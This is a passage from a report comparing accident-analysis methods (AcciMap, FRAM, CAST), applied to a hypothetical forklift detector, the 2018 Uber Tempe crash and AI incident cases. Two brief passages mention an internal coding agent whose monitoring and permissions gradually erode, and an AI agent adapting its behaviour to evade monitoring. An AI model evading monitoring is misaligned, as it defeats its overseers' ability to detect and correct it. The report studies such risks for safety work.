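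A list of example causes helps only if it includes the right ones. HPOG's long table of examples includes "training", but this means staff training. The equipment entries include defective, ageing and poorly maintained items, none of which describes a detector that works to specification but was never trained on pictures of a certain kind of lamp. An analyst who relied on the table would have less reason to ask about the training pictures than one who started without a list.

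Waterson and colleagues suggest that worries about consistency may be partly misplaced, since people use AcciMaps to understand an accident and to persuade others that it had more than one cause. This defence is fair when a site manager, a supplier and a safety officer are working through one collision together. It is much weaker when a regulator wants to use the map to make a supplier retrain its detector, because the supplier will ask whether another analyst would have drawn the same arrow.

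## FRAM: analysing how ordinary variation combines

An analyst who uses FRAM describes activities one at a time, writing down what each one needs and what it produces. Two activities become linked when one is listed as producing something the other needs, so the analyst does not draw arrows from causes to effects. The free software that Hollnagel recommends does not let users draw the links themselves. If the forklift's supplier disputes a link, it has to dispute a description, such as the claim that the detector depends on the lighting, and somebody can usually test that.

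Hollnagel first published the method in 2004 as the Functional Resonance Accident Model. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a literature review that Hollnagel co-wrote, recounts how FRAM's early users decided that it was a method rather than a model and was useful for more than accidents. They changed the name and kept the acronym. Researchers have since applied it to accidents including the capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise and the Tempe crash, but most of the growth in its use has been in studies of work where nothing has yet gone wrong.

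### The four principles

Hollnagel starts from the idea that success and failure have the same sources. If people worked on the day of an accident much as they do on any other day, removing the supposed cause may also remove something that normally keeps the work going. Investigators run this risk because they usually assume that something different happened that day, and try to find and remove it. Managers make adjustments like the higher threshold all the time, and most of them help.

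People have to adjust their work because nobody can specify it completely. Conditions change, and time, materials and information are nearly always short. The adjustments are approximate because of the same shortages, but they are usually close enough, partly because other people know roughly what to expect and can compensate.

A bad outcome can therefore occur even when no part is broken. Variation in one activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident by itself, or even to count as a malfunction, but variation in several activities can combine to produce an effect out of proportion to any of them.

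The last principle, functional resonance, gives the method its name. In mechanics, small pushes repeated at certain frequencies can make a structure swing widely enough to destroy it. Hollnagel compares this to activities whose ordinary variations reinforce one another. He argues that the reinforcement isn't purely random, because people respond to their conditions and to each other in fairly regular ways.

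Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe how ordinary variation might combine around a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. Over some months, staff grant the agent more exceptions to its permissions, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the requirements for human review unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as productivity demands and alert fatigue, so several safeguards weaken together. The analysis used public documents and no operational data, so this pattern is plausible but unconfirmed.

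### Work as imagined and work as done

Work as imagined is the work designers and managers have in mind when they write a procedure, while work as done is what people actually do. FRAM can represent either, but Hollnagel intends it mainly for work as done, because that is where people make adjustments.

He advises analysts to interview people at their workplace and to ask about daily routine rather than about the accident. His sample questions include what signals that an activity can begin, what people normally take for granted, and what they do when something they need is missing. In the warehouse, an analyst might learn that half the staff use the shortcut every day. The shortcut would be part of the site's normal work, and the site's plans would be wrong about where people walk. *Where the rubber meets the road*, a paper on clinical guidelines, makes the related point that people judge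 the same kind of adjustment "correct" or an "error" depending on how things turned out.

Researchers do not always follow this advice. Patriarca and colleagues found that FRAM studies drew on procedures and manuals about as often as on interviews and observation. More than half of the studies combined at least three kinds of source, which helps somewhat, since an interview can show where a manual is out of date.

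The distinction also applies to a detector's training. According to *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, which built a FRAM model from 28 observations of hospital wound care, developers of technical systems often design for work as imagined. The forklift's supplier did somewhat better, because its training pictures showed work as done in real warehouses, though at other sites.

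### Building a model

The analyst begins by naming the functions, which are the activities needed to get the job done. Each name is a verb phrase, such as "to stop the truck". Hollnagel suggests starting with four to six main functions and adding detail later, so that the team sees the whole activity before anyone becomes absorbed in one part of it. The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects:

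| Aspect | Meaning | For "to stop the truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | The detector's score |
| Output | The result | Truck at a standstill |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | Truck is in automatic mode |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | Working brakes |
| Control | What regulates it | The threshold |
| Time | When it must happen, or for how long | Before the truck reaches the person |

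Analysts may leave out aspects that do not matter, but Hollnagel warns that a model with only inputs and outputs is just a flow chart. Leveson classifies FRAM as a linear model, which would be fair for such a model.

Everything a function needs must be the output of some other function. An analyst who lists a threshold as a control therefore has to add a function for setting it. This could go on forever, so Hollnagel allows background functions, whose outputs the analyst assumes to be constant and does not explain further. All other functions are foreground functions.

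In the second step, the analyst describes how each output varies. An output may come too early, on time, too late or not at all. It may also be precise, acceptable or imprecise. A precise output meets the receiving function's needs, an acceptable one requires some adjustment by the receiver, and an imprecise one is unusable until somebody checks or interprets it. The variation may come from the function producing the output, from its surroundings, or from the outputs it receives.

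The third step is to trace the variation from function to function. In a driving-simulator study, *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021) distinguish links that amplify variation, dampen it or leave it unchanged. The analyst traces the variation for a particular occasion, because the general model contains every possible link and only some of them are active at any one time. For an accident, Hollnagel wants the analyst to model how the activity normally goes well and then compare that model with what happened.

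The fourth step is to propose ways to monitor and manage the variation without trying to eliminate all of it, because the same adjustments also make the work succeed.

### The forklift as six functions

A small model of the warehouse might look like this:

| Function (and who or what performs it) | What it receives | Output | How the output varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cross the floor (workers) | Control: what they expect trucks to do | Person in the truck's path | One worker took a shortcut |
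| To light the floor (site) | Not expanded | Light on the truck's path | Changed with the new lamps |
| To train the detector (supplier) | Not expanded | Trained detector | Constant |
| To score images (detector) | Input: person in the path; resources: light, trained detector | Score | 0.85, then 0.62 |
| To set the threshold (manager) | Input: number of needless stops | Threshold | 0.50, then 0.70 |
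| To stop the truck (control program) | Input: score; control: threshold | Truck at a standstill; number of needless stops | Stopped for people until the lamps changed |

The truck's needless stops influenced the manager. The analyst had to break a convention to show this influence in the AcciMap, because it ran upwards. A FRAM diagram has no up or down, so the analyst can draw the loop like any other connection.

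Every output of a foreground function must also connect to another function, and this adds a link missing from both earlier diagrams, from a truck stopping to the people who see it stop. If workers had learned that trucks always stop for them, the detector's long record of success may have encouraged the shortcut. Only interviews could confirm this, but it's a good example of success and failure having the same source.

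The analyst has to choose the model's period carefully. During a single trip across the warehouse, lasting perhaps a minute, the lamps and the threshold are constant and would count as background. The worker's route is then almost the only thing that varies, so the analysis ends up at the shortcut, as a traditional investigation would. Over several months, the lamps and the threshold both vary. Hollnagel makes the same point about written instructions, which are stable during a task but not over the years. Carlucci and colleagues treated the company's policies as background when modelling a single coding task and as foreground when studying slow drift.

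With the longer period, the analyst can trace how the two changes combined. Under the new lamps, the detector's output was 0.62. That output is precise if the threshold is 0.50, because the truck stops, and imprecise if the threshold is 0.70, because the truck doesn't stop. So whether the output was good enough depended on a decision by the manager, who had no part in producing it. Hollnagel's middle category, "acceptable", doesn't apply here because it requires a receiver that can adjust. A human driver who received a doubtful warning might slow down and look again, but the truck's program only compared two numbers.

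*Quantify resilience enhancement of UTS through exploiting connect community* (2017), a paper on urban transport, attributes resonance to variation that the receiving function fails to absorb. In the warehouse, the stopping function could absorb variation up to the original margin of 0.35. That was enough for either change alone but not for both, so the truck did not stop.

One way to manage this variation is to have the truck slow down for any score between 0.50 and 0.70 and stop for anything higher. A score of 0.62 would then slow the truck, and a false alarm in that range would delay the site less than a full stop. The site would have to test whether the slower speed was safe enough. It could also monitor the margin, as suggested in the CAST analysis, and let the manager adjust the threshold with the scores in view.

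### When one of the functions is a trained model

FRAM suits the detector in one important way, because the analyst does not need to find a fault in it. The analyst can enter the detector's scores of 0.85 and 0.62 as ordinary variation and then ask what each score affected.

Hollnagel's default assumptions are less helpful. He tells analysts to expect frequent, large variation from people, infrequent but large variation from organisations, and hardly any from technology unless they have reason to expect more. An analyst who accepts the default for technology may make the detector a background function and spend the whole investigation on the manager and the worker. Carlucci and colleagues had to override this default for their coding agent. They describe its output as varying in much the same way as a person's, but at the speed and scale of a machine, and suggest that FRAM may need a formal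 extension for such functions.

Hollnagel accepts some exceptions: software can vary because nobody really knows how it works internally, and any technology can vary outside the conditions it was designed for. The limits of those conditions are hard to identify for a trained detector. The supplier never stated a range of lighting, so nobody could have said whether the new lamps were outside it.

A detector's output also varies for different reasons from a coding agent's. A coding agent normally generates code partly at random, so the same request can produce different results. A detector with fixed parameters will normally give the same image the same score every time. Its scores vary because the images vary, and its training determines how strongly it responds to differences between them. Neither kind of variation resembles a person adjusting to conditions. A worker dazzled by the new lamps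 might have told somebody, but the detector only returned lower scores.

Hollnagel's best sources are the people who do the work, but for the detector the analyst needs tests and logs. Comparing the two kinds of lamp, which would also test a link in the AcciMap, is a start, but FRAM needs the whole spread of the detector's scores, so the pictures should also show people at several distances and in different clothes. Logs from ordinary days are useful too, but they can mislead. If the truck saves an image only when it stops, the log will contain every false alarm but no images of people the truck failed to stop for.

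*Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) includes a proposal to pair FRAM diagrams with a formal specification, because the diagrams do not show the detail inside an activity. This would work well for the truck's stopping rule but not for the detector, which has no written rule to specify.

Carlucci and colleagues point out that updating the model can change a function's variation overnight, while the monitoring remains calibrated to the old version. If the supplier retrained the forklift's detector and it then typically gave people a score of 0.75, the site would need new tests and perhaps a new threshold, even if the new version were better at telling people from pallets.

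They also note that FRAM is limited by its assumption that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. The assumption is harmless for an image detector, but an AI agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate it. An analyst who described that evasion as ordinary variation would misunderstand the incident.

### Government, and the measurement of resonance

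Critics can fairly say that FRAM gives little guidance on regulators and government. Hollnagel states that a FRAM model has no levels, so it lacks an equivalent of the empty government row that prompted a question in the AcciMap. He would reply that the method describes large and small activities in the same way. An analyst can add "to write safety rules" as a function, with the requirement for a detector as its output, then expand that function to ask what information the rule writers had.

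This reply shows that an analyst can ask the question in FRAM but can also easily avoid it. Once "to write safety rules" has an output, it can stay in the background and the software will treat the model as complete. The missing retest is even harder to represent. It had a box in the AcciMap, but a model of work as done contains only what people do, and nobody at the site retested anything. The retest would probably appear only in the fourth step, as a recommendation.

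Some researchers have added levels to FRAM, and Patriarca and colleagues trace this work back to a framework by Rasmussen. They also cite a maritime study in which participants used FRAM to find organisational hazards that a fault tree alone had not revealed. This is evidence that FRAM can identify hazards beyond the actions of people at the scene, but fault trees are fairly weak at finding organisational hazards, and a comparison with AcciMap would have been a harder test.

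The other common complaint is that "resonance" is only a metaphor. An engineer can calculate the frequency at which a bridge will swing dangerously, but FRAM has no equivalent quantity. Hollnagel concedes that the method is more qualitative than quantitative, and says this is mostly because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers.

Many people have tried to supply such a measure. In the earliest attempt that Patriarca and colleagues describe, from 2011, each function has a score for its variability, and each link has a coefficient for how much it damps or amplifies that variability. Later researchers ran thousands of simulated cases with randomly varying functions, or used fuzzy logic, which handles vague grades such as "rather late". One team applied fuzzy logic to the Cali crash and traced how departures from standard procedure grew in the cockpit. Others used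 software to search for combinations of small variations that break a safety requirement, although the computing effort has restricted this to small models. Grabbe (2024), in *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety*, lists a measure called "system resonance". Slater (2025), in *What is a Function in FRAM?*, goes furthest, claiming that FRAM now allows quantitative prediction of how outputs vary. The variety of these proposals suggests that Hollnagel's concession still holds, because researchers have not agreed on a measure.

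A learned component may be easier to measure than most functions, because its output is often already a number. Suppose that scores in the warehouse are normally distributed around a typical value *m*, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The chance of missing a person is Φ((*t* − *m*)/0.08), where *t* is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the old lamps and the old threshold, the truck misses about six people in a million. The higher threshold alone raises this to 3%, and the new lamps alone raise it to about 7%. Both together raise it to 84%, whereas adding the two separate effects would give 10%.

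The gap between 10% and 84% is a reasonable measure of what Hollnagel means by a disproportionate outcome. An analyst can calculate it because the lamps and the threshold act on the same scale, and because somebody can photograph enough people to estimate the scatter. The pressure on the manager and the workers' trust in the trucks have no such scale, so any number for them would have to start from somebody's judgement.

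## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, analysed with all three methods

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Stanton and colleagues analysed the crash with AcciMap, FRAM, CAST and five other methods, and concluded that AcciMap was the best of the eight. The official investigation, which was unfinished at the time, later produced a second-by-second record of what the car's software did, so anyone can now check the three analyses against facts the analysts did not have.

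### The crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), twenty months after the crash. According to the report, the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at nearly 45 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was crossing from the central median towards the right-hand side of the road, at a place with no crosswalk.

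Uber's software used the car's radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the goal that went with its class (a vehicle would normally follow its lane) and from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. With no earlier positions to go on, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. Herzberg's class changed again and again:

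| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
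| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software did not predict that Herzberg would be in front of the car. It either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the next lane, but she was walking across both lanes.

The software also had no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their measured movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

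A rough calculation shows how much the wrong predictions mattered. Uber limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², and limited how quickly the deceleration could build up to 5 m/s³. At 45 mph, or about 20 m/s, the braking would take 1.4 seconds to build up. The car would travel about 26 metres in that time and another 16 metres before it stopped. It normally covered those 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so to stop short of Herzberg it had to begin braking at least 2.1 seconds before the impact. At that moment, the software's latest prediction was still a bicycle travelling along the next lane. (The car may not have needed to stop completely. Police calculated that Herzberg would have been clear of it after another 2.1 feet, or 64 cm, as Macrae (2022) recounts in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*.)

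The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, when braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent it. Uber's rules for such emergencies stopped the software from braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The forklift manager raised the threshold for a similar reason. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking.

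Uber relied on the car's operator to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

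The investigators also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators had contributed to the crash. Uber had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It recorded its operators' behaviour but rarely checked the recordings. According to Macrae, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in October 2017, and had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

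Arizona did not review a company's safety plans before letting it test self-driving cars on public roads, and the federal government let companies choose whether to submit a safety assessment. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB put the operator first among the causes but addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations.

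### What each analysis found

Stanton and colleagues wanted to recommend a method for investigating road collisions in Britain. They chose the Tempe crash because the method would have to work for automated cars as well as ordinary ones. They used the investigators' short preliminary report and press accounts.

Stanton and colleagues' Actor Map has 19 actors, ranging from the International Organization for Standardization to the road and the bicycle. Their AcciMap links 39 decisions, actions and events. One branch begins in California, where the state revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute over permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged Uber to test in Arizona instead. Another branch concerns Uber's decision to disable the Volvo's own safety system, which left the car's emergency braking unable to respond. Stanton and colleagues drew 21 recommendations from the AcciMap,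 including technical standards for on-road testing, compulsory permits, two drivers in each car, and a rule that drivers put their phones in the glovebox.

The FRAM model has 13 functions, 7 of which deviated from normal. Herzberg did not read the no-crossing sign, find a safe place to cross or check for traffic. The automation had trouble classifying her and did not warn the driver. The driver did not watch the road properly, and neither the driver nor the automation controlled the car in time. None of the 13 functions belongs to a manager, a regulator or a government.

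The CAST analysis found flaws at every level. At the top, there were no international standards for safe vehicle automation, and Volvo had allowed Uber to disable its safety system. Further down, the local authority had built a brick path on the median that looked like part of a crossing, and Uber's training did not stop drivers from using their phones. The diagram also includes the police, because they had not stopped a pedestrian who was under the influence of drugs. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the flaws were mainly in control rather than feedback, meaning that people and devices had mostly failed to act, not lacked information.

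They then rated all eight methods. These are the main ratings for the three:

| Criterion | AcciMap | FRAM | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| System levels covered, out of 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Causation claims met, out of 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Ease of use | High | Low | Low |
| Time needed | Low | High | High |
| Training needed | Low | High | Medium |
| Simplicity of interpretation | High | Low | Medium |
| Traceability of influences | High | Medium | Medium |
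| Suitability for road accidents | High | Low | High |
| Built-in classification of causes | No | No | Yes |
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The causation claims are the seven that Stanton drew from Rasmussen's framework. Reliability means that different analysts, or the same analyst on different occasions, reach the same result. "Not applicable" is an odd rating for reliability, because anyone can ask whether two analysts would draw the same FRAM model. It presumably means that there were no studies to rate. If so, AcciMap's "medium" is some evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that AcciMap is more reliable than a method rated "not applicable".

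### Why AcciMap came first

The criteria favoured AcciMap. Both the six system levels and the seven causation claims come from Rasmussen, who designed AcciMap to represent them. Stanton and colleagues partly acknowledge this, remarking that AcciMap's good performance is perhaps no surprise, but they still count it as a reason to recommend the method. Another founder's principles would probably have favoured a different method. Criteria based on Hollnagel's, for example, would have included whether a method describes normal work and whether it can show ordinary variations reinforcing one another, and FRAM would have done very well.

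The scores are also not a very good measure of how systemic a method is. Fault tree analysis meets five of the seven causation claims and FRAM meets three, although Stanton and colleagues say that FRAM takes a systems approach and fault tree analysis doesn't.

The raters were Stanton, Salmon and Walker, three of the paper's four authors. They had between 17 and 32 years of experience in human factors and had analysed the same crash with every method, which few outside raters could have done. The result does not look like self-promotion, since Stanton is one of the inventors of EAST-BL, another method in the comparison, and it was not rated best. But the paper includes no independent ratings and no measure of how far the three agreed, so readers cannot tell how much the result depends on their shared views. Experts are also not the best judges of how easy a method is for a beginner.

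Stanton and colleagues also covered the three analyses unequally. They gave the AcciMap an Actor Map, two extra levels and a full table of recommendations, while FRAM and CAST each got a diagram and a few paragraphs in an appendix. The AcciMap's 21 recommendations therefore do not show that it produces more than the other two methods, for which they published no list. Because one team did all eight analyses from the same sources, the same few facts appear in nearly all of them. This makes the diagrams easy to compare, but gives little evidence of what separate teams would have found using one method each.

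The practical ratings are more convincing because they do not depend on Rasmussen's theory, and an AcciMap plausibly takes less time than a CAST analysis. About 1,700 people die on British roads each year, and Stanton and colleagues accept that investigators could not produce even an AcciMap for every death. AcciMap is a sensible choice for a new investigation branch with that caseload and little money, but this does not mean it is the best method for finding out what went wrong in a self-driving car's software.

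### What the final report changed

Some of what the analysts took to be facts turned out to be wrong or incomplete:

| In the 2019 analyses | In the NTSB's final report |
|---|---|
| The road was unlit | Street lights lit the road, and five of the six near the crash were working |
| The software identified the pedestrian at the third attempt | The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and her class changed many times |
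| The software called for emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it | Uber's own system delayed braking for a second and then ruled out hard braking; Uber had separately switched off the Volvo's system |
| The pedestrian did not obey a small, unlit sign | The nearest signs faced the road, and after the crash the city added signs that people on the median could see |

The position of the signs affects the FRAM model most. One of its seven off-normal functions is reading the sign, but Herzberg was coming from the median, so she may only have been able to see the back of it. Hollnagel's procedure might have revealed this, because an analyst who lists a readable sign as a requirement of the function must also say who provides it. The lighting affects the AcciMap, since one of the 21 recommendations is to improve the lighting. That might still be worthwhile, but an unlit road is no longer the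 reason to do it.

The mistakes about the software matter more. All three analyses record that it classified Herzberg late or wrongly and did not warn the driver, but none mentions its path prediction. The AcciMap has a box reading "Vehicle classifies object at 3rd attempt", and the CAST diagram lists the early misclassification as an unidentified hazard. The FRAM model has functions for detecting and classifying obstacles, but none for predicting their paths. A reader would conclude that Uber needed a better classifier and an earlier warning for the driver. Both would probably have helped, but the changes of class were so harmful because after each one the software stopped using Herzberg's tracking history to predict her path.

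None of the 21 recommendations would have corrected this directly. The closest is a general recommendation that Uber analyse its human and technical risks. The NTSB did not recommend changing the path prediction either, but by then Uber had already changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed.

The CAST finding that the flaws lay mainly in control also looks doubtful now, because much of what came out later concerns feedback. Uber had recordings of its operators but seldom looked at them. The software gave the operator no sign that it had detected an emergency and was delaying its response. According to Macrae, operators regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, yet the software's handling of such pedestrians remained undeveloped. An analyst with these facts would probably conclude that control and feedback had both failed, and might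 well recommend repairing the feedback first.

The upper levels of the AcciMap match the official findings much better. The AcciMap showed that Arizona allowed testing without special permits, and the NTSB later recommended that the state require an application and have experts review it. The AcciMap and the official findings both include the decision to disable the Volvo's braking and the use of a single operator. However, the AcciMap has no box for Uber's failure to supervise its operators, which the investigators treated as a major contributing factor. The CAST diagram comes closer to including this failure, because it has a level for Uber's supervisors and lists Uber's inadequate procedures for keeping drivers off their phones.

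### Which method would have led to the faults in the software?

Stanton and colleagues could not have answered this question, because the relevant facts came out after their study. The comparison below is this report's own analysis, not a finding of theirs or the NTSB's. It benefits from hindsight, since an analyst who already knows about the tracking history can reach it with any method. It is fairer to ask which method would have led an analyst to the right question from the early facts alone. Those facts were that the software had classified Herzberg as unknown, then as a car and then as a bicycle, and that the Uber had not braked.

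CAST leads the analyst most directly to the lost tracking history. In its third step, the analyst treats the driving software as a controller and asks what its process model contained when it failed to brake. "A bicycle" is an incomplete answer, because the car needs to brake for a bicycle only if the bicycle is heading into its path. The analyst therefore has to ask where the software expected the bicycle to go, how it worked that out, and what happened to the calculation when the software reclassified the object.

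CAST also leads an analyst to the missing case of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Leveson requires a process model to include the ways the controlled process can change, which for a car in a city include somebody stepping into the road at any point along it. An analyst who compared these changes with the software's goals would find that none of the goals covered this case.

The published CAST analysis ends with the control structure and its labelled flaws, so it does not reach the questions about the process model. Those questions belong in a further stage that Stanton and colleagues describe, in which the analyst examines selected parts of the structure more closely. But they call this stage an analysis of "key personnel", and anyone who took that literally would examine the driver and her supervisors and leave out the software.

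FRAM is nearly as good for the tracking history, provided the analyst includes a function for predicting paths. The early facts were enough to suggest this function, since automated braking depends on estimating where an object is going. The analyst would then list what the function needs, including the object's class and earlier positions, and find the functions that supply them. This would lead the analyst to ask whether the earlier positions remained available when the class changed.

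FRAM also describes the fault better than CAST does. A person pushing a bicycle looks a little like a cyclist and a little like a pedestrian, so some variation in the classification is to be expected. The variation was dangerous because the prediction function amplified it. A small change in the classification caused a complete loss of information about where the object was going. If the prediction function had kept the object's earlier positions, it could have absorbed much of this variation, even with the same unreliable classifier.

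FRAM depends on interviews to identify pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk as an issue. An analyst who asked the operators about an ordinary shift would have heard about people crossing wherever they liked, and could then have asked how the software handled them. The published model relied on documents and press accounts, and it marks functions only as normal or off normal, so it looks more like a list of failures than a description of everyday work.

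AcciMap helps less with either fault. The analyst asks how each cause came about, so the box about the third attempt should lead to a question about the classifier. The obvious answers are poor sensors, darkness or inadequate training data, all of which lead away from the path prediction. The AcciMap has a box for the design of Uber's automation, and an analyst who learned about the tracking history from another source could put it there. The map would then help trace who approved the design and why nobody had assessed its risks.

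The missing pedestrian goal is a particular problem for AcciMap because it fails HPOG's test that the effect would probably not have happened without the cause. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a goal for pedestrians would not have changed its response to her. An analyst who applied the test strictly would leave the missing goal off the map, and the next pedestrian would face the same danger even if the software classified them correctly. CAST avoids this problem because its analyst looks for weaknesses in the controls as well as the causes of a particular crash.

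All three methods need facts about the crash that they cannot supply. The NTSB had those facts because Uber handed over a large set of recorded data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. Without that data, even a perfect CAST analysis would have raised useful questions but left them unanswered.

The lost tracking history also shows why an analyst should not blame every failure of an AI system on its training. Object classifiers of this kind are normally learned, but the rule that erased the tracking history appears to have been an ordinary design decision that an engineer could read and change. Better training might have made the classifier change an object's class less often, but each remaining change would still have erased the history. None of the three methods, as used here, explains why the classifier kept changing its output. Explaining that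 would require tests on the recorded sensor data and an examination of Uber's training examples, in particular whether they included people pushing bicycles at night.

### Macrae's reading of the crash

Macrae studied the same crash without using any of the three methods. He collected 48 public documents, including the NTSB's final report, Uber's safety reviews and investigative journalism. He labelled each relevant fact and compared the labels until he had a stable set of broader categories. He identified 24 patterns of risk under five headings: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew and didn't know) and cultural. His approach is sociotechnical, meaning it treats the technology and the people around it as one system.

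He lists both software faults under "hazard masking", his term for a pattern in which a technical feature hides or disguises a danger. The label suits the lost tracking history, since each change of class kept Herzberg's movement out of the path prediction. But applying it to the missing pedestrian goal as well obscures the difference between a fault that affected this crash and one that could contribute to a different one.

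Macrae also traces a "failure cascade" from one part of the software to the next. The classification failed, so the software had no useful prediction and the car took no early action. The one-second delay then used up most of the remaining time, and the braking rules prevented a hard stop. This account is close to what a careful FRAM analysis would show, but it runs in one direction and does not describe how each step normally varies.

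Macrae's account is strongest on the company. According to press reports, Uber introduced a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in November 2017 and restricted emergency braking a few days later. The reports also said that serious near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement, went unreviewed for several days, and that Uber had moved to a single operator because it wanted to record more self-driven miles. In Macrae's account, the pressure for miles weakened the supervision of the car, while the pressure for comfort led to the delay before braking. Stanton's AcciMap includes the competition to release the first fully autonomous vehicle, but it does not connect this commercial pressure to the details of the software as Macrae does.

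Several of these claims rest on journalists' unnamed sources, and Macrae describes the framework as provisional. He also built his categories from this one crash, so they should be expected to fit it. Another investigator could use the 24 patterns as a checklist but would need to add to them, because none concerns training data. The closest, "automation immaturity", refers only to a system often meeting situations it cannot handle.

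Macrae had the final report, which Stanton and colleagues did not have. Only his analysis includes the tracking history, but that doesn't show that his approach is better than the three methods. A fair comparison would give the final report to separate teams, each using a different method, and see which teams traced the crash to the path prediction and which stopped at the classifier.

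## Case reports that apply one method to a failure of software or an algorithm

Most published case studies apply one method to one failure, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They can still show whether a method can handle a learned component in a real case, but such studies are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as "nascent" in AI safety. As an example of analysing the causes of a single incident, it cites Mylius (2024), who used fault trees and had language models infer possible causes from incident reports.

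The most useful CAST example is by Walsh and Schulker of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They reviewed 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, then used CAST to analyse one case from the database, which involved a healthcare algorithm.

### A review of 100 incidents

Walsh and Schulker selected incidents using labels that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already applied to part of the database. The labels record whether AI played a meaningful role, whether the system could act on the physical world through hardware, and whether a specific person or organisation suffered tangible harm. Walsh and Schulker concentrated on incidents in which AI played a meaningful role and which either involved tangible harm or were near misses. They left out entries where the risk was real but not imminent.

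They found 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Four of the losses were common:

| Loss | Where it mainly occurred | Common hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury; damage to property | Mobile AI systems, and some medical decision support | System did not keep a minimum separation |
| Loss of freedom; loss of income or benefits | Decision support in social services, courts and workplaces | System imposed sanctions or withheld benefits |

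They concluded that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them and the solutions may be. The conclusion about losses and hazards is convincing but not very surprising. Cars collided and officials wrongly refused benefits long before machine learning, and a category as broad as "death or injury" would fit almost any technology. The conclusion is still useful to a company writing its first list of hazards for an AI system, because it can start from its industry's existing lists.

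The 100 incidents provide much less evidence about unsafe control actions. News stories normally report who was hurt, but to identify an unsafe control action, an analyst also needs to know what the controller did and what information it had. According to Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, outsiders can nearly always find out what an AI system was for and can often find out what technology it used, but they seldom know exactly why it failed, so experts usually have to infer the cause. Walsh and Schulker were therefore right to write only that unsafe control actions "may" be specific to AI.

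### A healthcare algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, but places are scarce because the programmes are expensive. In the case Walsh and Schulker analysed, developers had trained a model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of medical need. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs got a place automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th went to a doctor for evaluation.

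In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared patients who had the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker than the white ones. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less at the same level of illness, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

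In their CAST analysis, Walsh and Schulker define the loss as death or injury, the hazard as a failure to enrol high-risk patients, and the safety constraint as a requirement that the system enrol them. This wording is a little unhelpful, because there were too few places for any algorithm to enrol everyone at high risk. The failure was that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. A constraint that equally sick patients must have an equal chance of a place would have led more directly to a comparison between groups.

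They then examine four controllers:

| Controller | Part in the loss | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
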